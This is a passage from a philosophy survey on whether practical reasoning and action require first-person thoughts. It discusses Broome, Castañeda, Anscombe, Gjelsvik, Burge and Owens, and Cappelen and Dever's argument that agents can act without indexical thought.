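then she intends that *p*. The requirement applies to the whole conditional, so she can also satisfy it by giving up one of the beliefs. The second and third conditions are there to confine it to things that she thinks depend on her intention.

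The first condition includes the words "she herself" because of cases like the supermarket one. Broome imagines that Letizia believes the owner of a dead donkey ought to bury it. She is the owner but doesn't realize it, and she doesn't intend to bury anything. Broome says she need not be irrational. She would be irrational only if she had a belief she could express as "I ought to bury the dead donkey" and, with the other conditions met, still didn't intend to bury it.

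*Enkrasia and de se Ascriptions* (Frápolli and Villanueva 2015) quotes a similar case at sea from his book. You believe that the ship's mate ought to learn astral navigation. The last mate has just fallen overboard and you have succeeded him, but no one has told you. You believe, of the person who is in fact you, that he owns this ought. You may still be fully rational if you don't intend to learn it.

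The same verdict applies to the unaware shopper. He attributes the ought to the right owner but doesn't recognize it as his own. Once he does, he is irrational if he believes that righting the sack depends on his intention but doesn't intend to right it.

So far Broome needs the first person once, to identify who owns the ought, but Frápolli and Villanueva think he needs it twice. They argue that people own some oughts about what others should do, and that Enkrasia does not connect those oughts with intentions. The belief should therefore be that you yourself ought that you *yourself* do the act.

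Broome replies with a stranger version of the donkey case. Letizia believes that she has perfect command over all donkey owners, and that she herself ought that the owner of the dead donkey buries it. If she doesn't intend that the owner buries it, she is irrational, even if she is the owner and doesn't know it. She has to take the *ought* as her own, but she need not think of the burying as something she will do.

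The reply depends on whether an ought can have one person as its owner and another person's act as its content. Many philosophers think it cannot. Broome supports the possibility with an example from Christen Krogh and Henning Herrestad, in which a manager has an obligation that the company's financial statement is reported to the board every month. A helpful assistant sends it in without asking, which fulfills the manager's obligation although the manager has done nothing. Broome claims only that the example stands until someone shows it to be impossible.

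If Broome is right, practical reasoning can have a first-person premise and an impersonal conclusion. Letizia reasons from "*I* ought that the owner buries it" to the intention that the owner buries it, and the content of that intention does not mention her as herself. But conditions 2 and 3 are also first-personal, since they are beliefs about what would result from *her own* intention. And unless the donkey owners obey her thoughts directly, she has to give an order, and one would still need to show that she can intend to give it without thinking of herself as the one who will give it.

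Frápolli and Villanueva also doubt that "I" is enough to secure ownership. They cite François Recanati's example of a patient with schizophrenia who is conscious of the thought "I am good and omnipotent" but takes it to belong to someone else who has implanted it in him. An alien thought of the form "I ought to do this" should not bind him to any intention. Broome answers that the patient does not believe that he himself is good and omnipotent, and is in no position to say so. The reply looks right, since being conscious of a thought is different from believing it.

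### From the belief to the intention

Enkrasia specifies which combinations of belief and intention are rational, but not how a person gets from the belief to the intention. Often the intention just appears when someone comes to believe, say, that they ought to take a break from work. Broome's *Précis* (2015) says that people sometimes make the step by reasoning, which he regards as something they do. In what he calls enkratic reasoning, they begin with the belief that they ought to take a break and conclude with the intention to take one.

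On his account, a person reasons by operating on the contents of his attitudes, following a rule. The reasoning is correct if the rule matches a "basing permission", a permission of rationality to hold one attitude on the basis of others. For example, rationality permits believing *q* on the basis of believing *p* and believing that if *p* then *q*. It also permits intending to take a break on the basis of believing that one ought to. The person doesn't need a further belief that he ought to *have* this intention.

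The permission and the requirement are separate claims. Someone could agree that people may base intentions on ought-beliefs but deny that they are irrational whenever they fail to. Someone could also hold that a person must have the intention but is not permitted to form it on the basis of an ought-belief.

The weak-willed shopper thinks "I ought to right this sack" but walks on. On Castañeda's account, he endorses a proposition about what he ought to do but not the practition "I to right it". On Broome's, he believes he ought to right the sack but doesn't intend to, so he violates Enkrasia if he also believes that righting it depends on his intending to.

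### A special content or a special attitude?

Bratman presents Castañeda's theory as a rejection of the view that intending and believing are simply different attitudes. On that view, someone who predicts that he will run and someone who intends to run can have the same proposition in mind, "I will run", and differ in their attitude to it, so practitions are unnecessary. Bratman rates Castañeda's theory among the most subtle and thorough recent theories of how thought relates to action, but his questions about it lead up to a challenge to its basic conception of practical thinking.

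Wilfrid Sellars, one of Castañeda's teachers, had proposed something in between. In his regimented English, "will" makes predictions and "shall" expresses intentions. To intend to right the sack is to think "Shall [I will right the sack]". The brackets contain an ordinary proposition, and the operator "shall" marks it as intended. The logic of intentions then derives from the logic of propositions, since "Shall [*P*]" implies "Shall [*Q*]" whenever *P* implies *Q*. Castañeda instead puts the practical element inside the content, between the subject and the verb.

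An example from Broome shows why it is risky to apply the logic of propositions to intentions. A woman believes that she will visit Venice, and that if she does, people selling handbags will pester her. She may correctly conclude that they will pester her. But if she *intends* to visit Venice and has the same conditional belief, it would be absurd for her to conclude by intending to be pestered. The propositions are the same in both cases, so they alone cannot determine whether the reasoning is correct.

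Broome says he was once taken in by a more tempting example, in which someone intends to visit Venice, believes that if she visits Venice she will buy a ticket, and so intends to buy a ticket. This has the same form as the handbag case, though it looks like sensible reasoning about means. He concludes that correct reasoning from ends to means must have a different form. One of his requirements is that people intend what they believe to be a means implied by an end they intend.

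The handbag case is a problem for Sellars if his rule may draw on the thinker's beliefs about the circumstances. It is less of a problem for Castañeda, because "I to visit Venice" is a practition and "I visit Venice", the first part of the conditional, is a proposition, so nothing follows from the premises. But then he needs another rule to reach "I to buy a ticket", and that rule has to exclude side effects. Limiting practitions to actions would exclude being pestered, but not waking the neighbours, which a person can do, and foresee doing, merely by leaving early for the airport. So Castañeda still needs a notion of means, even though he gives practical conclusions a special kind of content.

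Broome's solution is to keep ordinary propositions and have the reasoner track attitudes. "I shall go to Venice" can express either a belief or an intention, so anyone who reasons in words can confuse the two. Broome therefore says that people reason with "marked contents", each labelled with the type of attitude it belongs to. The label for intention largely serves the same purpose as Castañeda's "to".

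The two proposals differ most clearly over compound thoughts, because Broome's label applies to a whole content and Castañeda's "to" can occur in one part of it. Suppose a woman intends to leave the building if the alarm goes off. If she intends that the whole conditional proposition be true, she could carry out her intention by disabling the alarm. "If the alarm goes off, I to leave" avoids this, because "to" marks leaving as the thing to do, while the alarm is only a circumstance. A defender of the attitude view can reply that she has a conditional intention to leave, which takes effect only if the alarm goes off. That seems reasonable, although it complicates the attitude to keep the content simple.

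Treating intention as a separate attitude may therefore make practitions unnecessary, but it does not remove the first person. Perry intends to make true the proposition "*I* will right the sack". If he intended only that the shopper with the torn sack will right it, he might carry out his intention by walking faster to catch the shopper and tell him.

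## Anscombe and Gjelsvik: the first person in the form of practical inference

For Castañeda and Broome, practical reasoning leads to an intention, which the person may or may not carry out. Anscombe held in *Intention* (1957) that the reasoning ends in the action itself. Olav Gjelsvik builds on her work in *Indexicals: What They Are Essential For* (2016), arguing that if an action can be a conclusion, it must have a content, and that this content must include "I".

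### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe's best-known example is a man moving his arm up and down. By moving his arm he works a pump, by working the pump he sends poisoned water to a house, and by sending the water he poisons the people inside. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, uses this example as the key to Anscombe's book. If someone asks the man why he is moving his arm, he can say "to work the pump", and he can answer the same question about the pumping. Anscombe thinks this is one action with several descriptions. The man's answers also give the order of his practical reasoning, even if he never went through it in his head.

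The man knows what he is doing "without observation", meaning that he does not have to watch himself to find out. During the chase, Perry could likewise have said straight off that he was pushing a cart and following a trail, and why. But he had to look in the cart to find out that he was spilling sugar, which he was not doing intentionally.

Gjelsvik uses this kind of knowledge to identify intentional actions before he says what they are. He begins with everything people know about themselves without observation and keeps only the physical actions. He then removes involuntary ones, such as jumping at the bark of a crocodile. A person who jumps knows without observation that he jumped, but must hear the bark to know what made him jump. That leaves actions whose causes the agent also knows without observation.

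Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, calls Donald Davidson the most influential critic of Anscombe's claim that people know what they are intentionally doing. In Davidson's example, a man presses hard on a page as he writes, hoping to produce ten legible carbon copies. If he succeeds, he produces them intentionally, but while writing he doesn't know whether he is succeeding. Gjelsvik points out that even Davidson seems to accept that an agent knows what he is doing under *some* description. The man with the carbon paper knows that he is writing.

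### The same premises in a different use

In *Intention* Anscombe held that practical and theoretical reasoning differ in form. In "Practical Inference", which she wrote in 1974, she said that the premises and their logical relations are the same in both, and that the difference lies mainly in "the service to which these considerations get put". Small discusses an example of hers with two premises:

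- If plants take in certain substances, they grow spectacularly.
- If those substances are in the soil, the plants take them in.

Neither of these premises contains "I". A gardener who wants spectacular growth can work back through them and end by putting the substances in the soil, while a botanist who finds the substances already there can work forward and predict spectacular growth.

Anscombe also leaves the agent's wants out of the premises. A farmer who wants a Jersey cow goes to the Hereford market because it has good ones. That fact is a premise, but "I want a Jersey cow" is not. The want explains why the farmer uses the premise as a reason to go, when someone who wished to avoid cows would use it as a reason to stay away. Alvarez (2010), in *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, agrees that such statements are not normally premises, and that the reasoning is the same in practical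 and theoretical cases.

G. H. von Wright had proposed that practical inference is distinctively first-personal, because the person with the aim must also be the person who draws the conclusion. Anscombe rejected this with a counterexample. A woman tells a man that she wants to get a message to N by four o'clock, and that she won't unless he takes it. She hands it to him and he takes it, perhaps "woodenly", without sharing her aim or believing what she said. Anscombe says he has drawn the practical conclusion from her premises. Small finds this hard to believe, because if the man acts on what she says, he presumably has some aim of his own, such as keeping his job, and draws his conclusion from that.

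The example may show that one person can act on another's aim, but the messenger still has to understand that "you" means him. If the woman left the message on a table in front of two messengers, and each thought she was talking to the other, neither would take it.

Small thinks that Anscombe was wrong to treat the premises as neutral between the two uses. What the gardener relies on, in his view, is that *she can* make the plants grow by putting the substances in the soil. He writes such premises as

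doing A → doing B,

where the arrow means that the thinker can do B by means of doing A. It is a first-person thought, although the notation contains no "I". Small says that the knowledge that Will Small can do B by doing A is of no practical use to anyone, including himself. He has to know that *he* can. On this account the first person enters practical reasoning in the premises, before the reasoner reaches any conclusion.

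### "I" without reference

In "The First Person" (1975), Anscombe denies that "I" refers to anyone, which complicates any attempt to use her work to support first-person content. If she is right, people can have first-person knowledge of their actions without referring to themselves.

Wiseman (2017), in *What Am I and What Am I Doing?*, argues that this denial and the theory of action in *Intention* belong together. She draws on an imaginary society that Anscombe describes in the paper, where each person has a letter from B to Z on the chest and back, visible only to others, and the letter A on the wrist. People use the chest and back letters to report what others do, and "A" to report what they see themselves doing. When B says "A is walking", the report is true if B is walking.

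"A" refers to whoever uses it, as most philosophers think "I" does. On Wiseman's reading of the example, the important difference is that "A"-users learn what they are doing by observation. Someone who says "I am walking" normally has not first identified a person and then noticed that this person is walking. Anscombe calls such thoughts "unmediated" and, according to Heal in *Pragmatism and Anscombe on the First Person*, also took them to be "subjectless".

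The word "I" is not important in itself. Wiseman imagines a language in which people always express intentions using their own names, as in "NN will do such-and-such". They could still distinguish an intention from a prediction by the questions they thought relevant and the kinds of mistake they thought possible.

Few philosophers accept that "I" does not refer. Noonan, in *The First Person and “The First Person”*, sides with the majority and groups "I" with "here" and "now". Peter van Inwagen objects that Anscombe could validly reason from "I am Elizabeth Anscombe" and "Elizabeth Anscombe wrote *Intention*" to "I wrote *Intention*". This is hard to explain if "I" does not refer. Botterell and Stainton, in *An Anscombean Reference for ‘I’?*, think this objection is so obvious that Anscombe cannot have held the view it refutes. Taschek (1985), in *Referring to Oneself*, notes that she did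 give an account of when "I" sentences are true. Roughly, what X asserts with "I" is true if it is true of X.

Gjelsvik adopts Anscombe's account of practical knowledge but uses "I am Rolf" as a premise, and so treats "I" as referring to someone. If Wiseman is right that Anscombe's account of action cannot be separated from her denial that "I" refers, Gjelsvik cannot consistently accept the account and treat "I" as referring.

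### Taking to be true and making true

Gjelsvik's own theory starts from two ways a person can be related to a proposition. Someone who knows a proposition takes it to be true, and someone who acts intentionally makes a proposition true. He borrows the parallel from Timothy Williamson, who holds that intention stands to action as belief stands to knowledge.

Gjelsvik adapts a sign of Frege's to represent reasoning of both kinds. Frege wrote ⊢ in front of a thought to show that the thinker judges it true and is not just considering it. Gjelsvik writes ⊢<sub>T</sub> for taking a content to be true and ⊢<sub>P</sub> for making it true. He then works through the same example twice.

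| | Theoretical inference | Practical inference |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | ⊢<sub>T</sub> (I am driving to Stockholm) | ⊢<sub>P</sub> (I am driving to Stockholm) |
| Premise | ⊢<sub>T</sub> (If I am driving to Stockholm, I am turning left at crossing X) | ⊢<sub>T</sub> (If I am driving to Stockholm, I am turning left at crossing X) |
| Premise | ⊢<sub>T</sub> (This place is crossing X) | ⊢<sub>T</sub> (This place is crossing X) |
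| Conclusion | ⊢<sub>T</sub> (I am turning left at this place) | ⊢<sub>P</sub> (I am turning left at this place) |

The theoretical inference gives the driver knowledge of what she is doing. The practical one ends with her turning left, and its last line represents that turn. It also begins with an action, since she is already driving to Stockholm and the turn is part of that drive. The two columns contain the same sentences and differ only in the signs in their first and last rows.

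Gjelsvik accordingly distinguishes practical reasoning from theoretical reasoning about practical matters. "It would be best to turn left here" and "I ought to turn left here" are contents that a driver takes to be true. They can be premises of practical reasoning but never its conclusion. Anscombe made the same point by mocking the idea that reasoning about mince pies is a special kind of syllogism. On this view, the weak-willed shopper who thinks "I ought to right this sack" but walks on has completed theoretical reasoning about what to do, but no practical reasoning.

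The Stockholm example has a weakness that has nothing to do with "I". Gjelsvik says that practical inferences are valid by the usual logical standards, so he should also accept this one:

1. ⊢<sub>P</sub> (I am driving to Stockholm)
2. ⊢<sub>T</sub> (If I am driving to Stockholm, I am wearing down my tyres)
3. So, ⊢<sub>P</sub> (I am wearing down my tyres)

But the driver does not wear down her tyres intentionally. This is the same problem as Broome's about the handbag sellers in Venice, and Gjelsvik needs a way to limit the conclusions to means. Small's arrow would provide one, because wearing down the tyres is not a way of getting to Stockholm. But if Gjelsvik adopted it, the two columns would no longer share their middle premise.

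### Pressing the wrong button

Gjelsvik's argument that the content must include "I" depends on what he calls executive mistakes. A man in a lift knows which floor he wants and which button to press, but presses a different one. Unlike a man who presses the wrong button because he has misremembered the floor, he has no relevant false belief and has only failed to do what he was doing.

People can make executive mistakes only in their own attempts, and these mistakes concern what they do, not who does it. The man in the lift may fail to *press five*, but if he succeeds, he cannot have gone wrong by being the wrong person. If the content of his action were "Rolf is pressing five", it could also be false because he was not Rolf, but that would be a theoretical error about who he is. Gjelsvik excludes such contents because he thinks the content of an action should reflect only the ways in which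 the action itself can fail.

The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every action has an agent.
2. Agents perform only their own actions, and can make executive mistakes only in their own attempts.
3. Doing something intentionally is making a proposition true, so the first two points restrict what that proposition can be.
4. The proposition must represent the action to the agent as one that she herself performs.
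5. The reason is that she is committed to doing the thing herself, and not just to its getting done.
6. So the way in which the proposition represents her must ensure that her commitment is to her own doing.
7. She could understand a name or description that refers to her and still fail to realise that it does. The proposition must therefore present her in a way she cannot mistake, as only "I" does.

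If the agent is a group, the word is "we".

### When "Rolf" replaces "I"

Gjelsvik supports the argument by substituting names. Suppose a driver knows that he is Rolf. From ⊢<sub>P</sub> (I am driving to Stockholm) and ⊢<sub>T</sub> (I am Rolf), he can conclude ⊢<sub>P</sub> (Rolf is driving to Stockholm).

Rolf is also called Peter. In theoretical reasoning, anyone who knows that Rolf is driving to Stockholm and that Rolf is Peter can conclude that Peter is driving there. The practical version would go from ⊢<sub>P</sub> (Rolf is driving to Stockholm) and ⊢<sub>T</sub> (Rolf is Peter) to ⊢<sub>P</sub> (Peter is driving to Stockholm). This inference is legitimate only if the reasoner already knows that he himself is Rolf. Otherwise he could not be intentionally making it true that Rolf drives to Stockholm, so he would lack the first premise. If Rolf had forgotten his name, he could still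 be driving to Stockholm intentionally, but he would not have that premise.

The asymmetry is real, but it seems to support less than Gjelsvik claims. He says that every content a person makes true in acting intentionally contains the first-person indexical. Yet he lets Rolf reach ⊢<sub>P</sub> (Rolf is driving to Stockholm), which doesn't contain it. So an agent can apparently be practically related to a content with a name in it, provided he knows the name is his. The first person is then essential to what he has to know, as in Perry's argument about names, but not to every practical conclusion.

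Gjelsvik could answer that the content with the name is derivative, because Rolf makes it true that Rolf is driving only by making it true that *he* is, and he could not start from the name. This reply is sensible, but it requires giving up the claim about *all* contents.

### Must an agent represent that the act is hers?

Agents trivially perform only their own actions. The same is true of sneezing and digestion, and nobody needs to represent that fact to sneeze or digest food. Critics call it the overrepresentation fallacy to infer that agents must represent something because it is true of all of them.

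Gjelsvik goes beyond the trivial truth in step 5, which adds that the agent is *committed* to doing the thing herself. Digesting lunch involves no such commitment. If the driver intends to turn left, her passenger cannot carry out the intention for her by grabbing the wheel. But the content of her commitment need not mention her. Suppose a chairman asks for someone to stack the chairs, and a woman at the back raises her hand. Raising her hand makes her the one committed to stacking them, although "stack the chairs" names nobody.

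A defender of Gjelsvik will say that she must have understood that she was volunteering herself. She very likely did, but it is a further claim that this understanding is part of the content of what she then does.

The argument reaches that conclusion because step 3 makes the content a proposition. A proposition about turning left has to be about somebody's turning left, which raises the question of how it represents that person. Small denies that the content is a proposition. He thinks people intend and do "doables", such as turning left or eating an apple, which are expressed by verb phrases. Different people can do the same doable.

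If the content of the driver's action is just *turning left*, it does not present her at all, so she cannot misidentify herself in it. Leaving the agent out prevents mistaken identity just as effectively as using "I" does. Gjelsvik's claim that only the indexical can achieve this is therefore true only if the content has a place for the agent.

Gjelsvik can point out that people draw inferences from their actions together with what they know about themselves. A driver who is turning left and knows that she is Anna can infer that Anna is turning left, but the bare content *turning left* has no subject to replace with "Anna". Someone who prefers bare contents can answer that the driver infers this from her knowledge that she is turning left, which is ordinary first-person knowledge of what is happening. On this view, practical reasoning ends in a content without "I", and the "I" appears when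 the driver thinks about what she is doing.

Anscombe does not easily support Gjelsvik here. If "I" does not refer, the thought "I am turning left" cannot mistake one person for another, because it does not identify anyone. The first person would still belong to the form of practical knowledge, as part of how people know and speak about what they are doing, but it would not be a special way of referring to the agent.

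### If the conclusion is an intention

Gjelsvik treats the conclusion of practical reasoning as an action. Brunero, Broome and others think it can be an intention. The lift case supports them in the same way as the case of the shopper whose arm is paralysed. Gjelsvik says that in a purely executive mistake, the premises and the inference are in order but the conclusion does not occur. But it seems more natural to say that the man in the lift concluded by intending to press five and then pressed a different button.

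Most of the argument for "I" would still hold after the change. Intending to press five is also a commitment to pressing it oneself, so anyone who accepts step 5 for actions should accept it for intentions too. The objection about bare contents would also still apply, since a person can intend *to press five*.

Gjelsvik's explanation of why "I" is needed would not apply to an intention without an action. He traces the need for "I" to productive knowledge, in which the agent represents her action and makes it happen at the same time. Someone who intends to drive to Stockholm next week is not yet making "I am driving to Stockholm" true. Gjelsvik wants to explain intending in terms of doing things intentionally, but he leaves this for other work.

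Anscombe also opposed treating an intention as a mental state added to the action from outside. She argued that such a state could in principle single out any description of what the agent was doing as the intentional one. The man at the pump could then escape a charge of murder by deciding that his intention was only to earn his pay. Millgram thinks this argument alone will not convince someone like Bratman, for whom an intention is a state that directs the action and so has to fit what the agent is actually doing. Someone who holds that practical inference concludes in an intention therefore has a reasonable defence.

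### Whether beliefs need the first person too

Tyler Burge argues that the first person belongs to reason more generally, though so far it has seemed to belong especially to action. He holds that fully understanding reasons includes being inclined to respond to them. People evaluate many beliefs and actions, but only some evaluations call for an immediate change in the evaluator. The first-person concept marks out these evaluations by identifying the belief or action as one's own.

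Imagine a shopper who finds an unsigned note saying that the shop closes at ten and giving the word of the writer's cousin as evidence. She thinks the writer should not believe this on such weak grounds. In fact, she wrote the note herself and still believes it. Until she realises that the belief she is criticising is her own, the criticism gives her no immediate reason to change her mind. She resembles Perry criticising the messy shopper, except that what needs correcting is a belief. Boyle (2005), in *Kant and the Significance of Self-Consciousness*, defends the still more general thesis that rationality as such requires the capacity for self-consciousness.

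In *Deliberation and the First Person*, Owens disagrees with Burge about belief. He accepts that people have reflective control over their actions and that this requires self-consciousness, but he denies that anything similar holds for belief. He sides with Bernard Williams, who thought that only practical reasoning requires the first-person concept.

The shopper's note suggests one way to defend this view. If she asks herself when the shop closes, she can recall that her cousin is often wrong and become doubtful. This corrects her belief through thoughts about the cousin and the shop, without her considering whose belief it was. Perry cannot stop the leak by thinking harder about sugar and torn sacks. Burge could reply that the shopper has only changed her belief, and that critically evaluating it *as a belief* is a further ability that does require the first person.

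If Burge is right, the need for a first-person concept cannot be what makes reasoning practical. Gjelsvik can accept this, because in the Stockholm example both inferences contain "I" and the signs ⊢<sub>T</sub> and ⊢<sub>P</sub> distinguish them. He can also say that "I" has different roles in theoretical and practical reasoning. A theoretical reasoner may need the concept to evaluate her beliefs, but she can reach a conclusion that doesn't contain "I", such as that the shop closes at nine. In his view, a practical reasoner needs "I" in the conclusion itself.

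If Owens is right, practical reasoning differs from theoretical reasoning in requiring the first person. But theoretical reasoning can still use the first person, as Perry's did in the supermarket.

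## Cappelen and Dever: acting without first-person thoughts

Gjelsvik defended "I" in reply to Cappelen and Dever, who argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that someone can act without any first-person thought in his reasoning. They accept that people have such thoughts, and that one led Perry to stop his cart, but they deny that action requires them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their thesis that there are "no interesting or distinctive explanatory connections between indexicality and agency".

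### Swapping names in explanations

Perry argued that no name or description can replace "I" in the explanation of why he stopped, unless one adds that he believed he was that person. Cappelen and Dever reply that substitutions fail in the same way when no indexical is involved.

Suppose a shop assistant comes to believe that the man in the grey coat is making a mess, so she walks up to him and tells him about the sugar. The man is John Perry, but "she came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" doesn't explain why she approached the man in the grey coat, since she may not know what John Perry looks like. The explanation works again if we add that she believed John Perry was the man in the grey coat. This argument has the same steps as Perry's, but nobody would conclude from it that grey coats are essential to action.

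A context is opaque if replacing one expression in it with another for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Reports of belief are opaque, and so are explanations of action, because they cite beliefs. Cappelen and Dever argue that Perry found an instance of opacity and mistook it for a peculiarity of "I". Morgan (2023) illustrates this kind of scepticism with the mammals native to Wyoming or France. They have important things in common, such as warm blood, but they share these with all other mammals. First-person thoughts may likewise share only what all thoughts share.

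Ofra Magidor makes a similar criticism, aimed mainly at Lewis, in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015). She argues against the idea that self-locating attitudes force philosophers to replace possible worlds with centred worlds. Frege's puzzle about names shows how such a criticism can work. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, so on a common view of names "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Yet an astronomer can believe one and doubt the other. Sets of worlds therefore fail to capture some differences in belief even among people who know who and where they are. If a theory of belief needs an extra device to handle such cases, the same device might handle the two gods, which would make Lewis's centres unnecessary.

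The argument depends on whether one device can do both jobs. Valente, in *What is special about indexical attitudes?*, argues that indexical attitudes are special even if the usual examples are cases of ordinary opacity. He thinks any account of what it is to share another person's indexical attitude must give up some plausible thesis about attitudes. The difficulty already appeared in the case of Heimson, who shares Hume's belief in one sense and his own psychiatrist's in another.

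Stokke separates two claims that often go together. Essentialism is the claim that first-person thoughts are necessary for intentional action, and Exceptionalism is the claim that such thoughts require a departure from orthodox accounts of attitudes. Magidor's criticism of Lewis concerns Exceptionalism, while the question about practical conclusions depends more on Essentialism. A philosopher could accept that nobody can act intentionally without first-person beliefs but deny that these beliefs need a special theory.

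The opacity diagnosis therefore removes a reason to think that action requires "I", but it does not show that action is possible without it. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that Perry never inferred the importance of "I" from opacity. For Perry, the failed substitutions are a symptom of the role certain belief states play in producing action. The objection has some merit, because the assistant could equally have identified her man by his beard or his hat, whereas Perry's explanations repeatedly rely on "I". To answer the objection, Cappelen and Dever need examples of action without first-person thoughts.

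### François under the table

Cappelen and Dever call an explanation of an action by the agent's beliefs and desires a rationalization. A rationalization is impersonal if it cites no first-person thought. They argue against what they call the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim, the view that impersonal rationalizations are necessarily incomplete because they lack an indexical component.

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, use the main example of François, who dives under a table just before a bullet passes. They give two explanations, which are roughly as follows.

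| | Personal explanation | Impersonal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A bullet is about to hit François. | A bullet is about to hit François. |
| Belief | I am François. | – |
| Belief, inferred | A bullet is about to hit me. | – |
| Desire | that the bullet miss me | that the bullet miss François |
| Belief | If I duck under the table, it will miss me. | If François ducks under the table, it will miss him. |
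| Action | I duck under the table. | François ducks under the table. |

Defenders of the incompleteness claim think the right-hand column leaves a gap between the desire that François be safe and the act of moving, but Cappelen and Dever think it need not.

A good explanation can omit something that had to be present. For example, a dropped match can explain a fire without any mention of oxygen. Likewise, if François always had the thought "I am François" in the background, leaving it out of the explanation would not show that he could act without it. Cappelen and Dever therefore also claim that François need not represent himself as the one who acts, or his body as his own.

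In another of their examples, the agent doesn't think about himself at all, even by name. Herman believes that Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed. He wants her not to get hurt, and he closes the door. It therefore makes no difference whether he knows that he is Herman.

The incompleteness claim is about every possible action, so one possible agent who acts without first-person thoughts would refute it. Some philosophers retreat to the weaker claim that human beings, as they happen to be, need such thoughts. Cappelen and Dever answer that this is an empirical question about mechanisms in the head, which nobody can settle by reflection alone.

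### The action inventory

Someone who finds the impersonal explanation incomplete will not change his mind just because Cappelen and Dever find it complete. In the book, they therefore describe a way of producing action that would make it complete. In their model:

1. The agent has impersonal beliefs and desires, about himself under his name and about other people and things.
2. These give rise to impersonal intentions, such as the intention that François duck.
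3. The agent also has an action inventory, the range of actions that he is able to perform.
4. If an intention matches an item in the inventory, the action follows.
5. If it matches nothing, it idles and produces no action.

The model has to solve what they call the selection problem. If François's intentions don't mark out which actions are his own, something else must determine which of them he carries out. In the model, it is what he is able to do:

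| Intention | In François's inventory? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| that François duck under the table | Yes | François ducks. |
| that Nora duck under the table | No | The intention idles. |
| that the gunman drop his gun | No | The intention idles. |

Cappelen and Dever first wrote that action occurs when the agent "notices a match". If noticing a match means thinking "that is something I can do", the model still involves a first-person thought. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer avoids this problem by reading the model so that the match triggers the movement directly, without the agent having to be aware of the match.

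The unaware shopper raises a harder problem. He intends that the shopper with the torn sack set it upright, and he is able to set it upright, yet he keeps walking. So a match must depend on how the intention represents the agent, not only on whether it is in fact about him. Suppose that the inventory contains "John Perry sets the sack upright". Then the intention won't lead to action until Perry believes that the shopper with the torn sack is John Perry, and the model explains the whole chase without "I".

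But a man who has forgotten his name can still set a sack upright. His inventory must list his actions under some label that he cannot forget or misapply, and a defender of the essential indexical will say that such a label is equivalent to "I". Cappelen and Dever can answer that a label on a motor command is not a thought about oneself. They can also reply that they need only one possible agent who acts without first-person thoughts, and that this agent may be someone who remembers his name. They grant, for the sake of argument, that confusion about identity can affect explanations of action, but they discuss agents who aren't confused. Stephan Torre, Dilip Ninan and José Luis Bermúdez have challenged them with cases in which agents share their impersonal attitudes but act differently.

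In the 2017 paper, Cappelen and Dever call the model a "proof of concept" and regret that the book offered only one illustration, because readers took it for a theory of human action. The model shows one way action could work, and they think there are infinitely many others. They suggest constructing these by taking any theory that gives first-person thoughts a role, removing the thoughts, and having a god fill that role instead.

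### A helpful god and an executive

Occasionalism is the doctrine that God is the only cause. When one billiard ball hits another, God sees the impact and moves the second ball. Cappelen and Dever imagine an occasionalist world in which François believes that François is in danger and wants François not to be. A helpful god sees these attitudes and sends him under the table. A less helpful god would wait until François also believed "I am François", and an even stricter one would wait until François *knew* that François was in danger. The possibility of the strictest god doesn't show that every action requires knowledge. Likewise, they argue, the possibility of the less helpful god doesn't show that every action requires a first-person belief.

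An obvious objection is that the god moved François and François did nothing. Cappelen and Dever reply that the actual world might turn out to be occasionalist, and people would still be acting in it. They suggest that anyone who thinks François and the god are acting together imagine the god as less and less like a person, until only a force that sustains events remains.

Cappelen and Dever are careful not to claim too much from causation alone. They imagine a creature that scratches its nose whenever it wants a sandwich and believes that two and two make four. If any event caused by beliefs and desires is an action, this creature acts without first-person thoughts, which would settle the dispute. But many philosophers think that beliefs and desires have to cause an action in the right way, and in this creature they seem not to. The helpful god is a better case, because he sends François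 where it makes sense to go, given all of François's beliefs and desires. Defenders of the essential indexical will say that causing an action in the right way also requires François to see that he himself is in danger. Cappelen and Dever think this assumes the claim in dispute.

Cappelen and Dever also consider whether a god with direct control over reality would need first-person thoughts to act. If this god intends there to be a beer on the table, there is one. He has no hands to guide and no need to think about himself.

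A demigod called Semiramis has narrower powers. She can produce a beer by intending it, but not a biscuit. Keeping track of what she can do would be a kind of self-knowledge, but she can act without it. She could intend at random and sometimes succeed. Or electric shocks for biscuit intentions and ambrosia for beer intentions could train her out of the useless ones, without her having any beliefs about her powers. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people are demigods of this sort with respect to their fingers and toes. A person can twitch a finger without planning how to do it or working out where the finger is.

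Cappelen and Dever's executive, Jeeve Stobs, is too busy with the future of cloud computing to keep track of where he is. When he wants a beer he says "Beer!", and an assistant finds one and brings it to him. When he says "Go to Palo Alto!", an assistant carries him to a car. If he forgets how to call for help, his assistants monitor his brain and respond to his intentions directly. Stobs never needs to know where anything is in relation to himself, because his assistants keep track of that for him.

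Stobs becomes a less convincing example of someone who acts as his assistants' service improves. Someone who orders a beer acts by speaking. Once the assistants read his brain, Stobs wants a beer and they bring him one, just as attentive parents bring a baby what it wants. Cappelen and Dever would reply that everyone depends on such assistants, since systems people are unaware of work out the details of their movements. But Stobs's assistants are people with their own reasons for fetching the beer, which makes it easier to regard the fetching as their action and not his.

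### Companies as agents

Unlike helpful gods, companies exist. Cappelen and Dever, in *Acting Without Me*, give this argument:

1. Corporations do not have first-person mental states.
2. Corporations can act.
3. So first-person mental states are not essential for action.

To support the second premise, they point out that people explain, predict and judge the actions of companies in much the same way as those of individuals. Apple can act unfairly in firing someone, whereas a refrigerator can only act strangely. A company's actions can also differ from what its members want. In one of their examples, every member of Apple's board secretly wants the price of the iPhone to rise, but each believes that the others hate him and will vote against whatever he supports. They therefore all vote for a price cut, and Apple cuts the price.

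In defence of the first premise, they go through several accounts of what makes a thought first-personal:

| What makes a thought first-personal | Why it doesn't fit Apple |
|---|---|
| It arranges the world around the thinker's position. | Apple may have no position, and where its headquarters are makes no difference to how it designs a phone. |
| It locates things relative to the thinker's body. | Apple has no body in the normal sense, and what it can control changes constantly. |
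| It is about the thinker without containing a symbol for him. | Nobody knows how to tell which things a company represents with a symbol and which it doesn't. |
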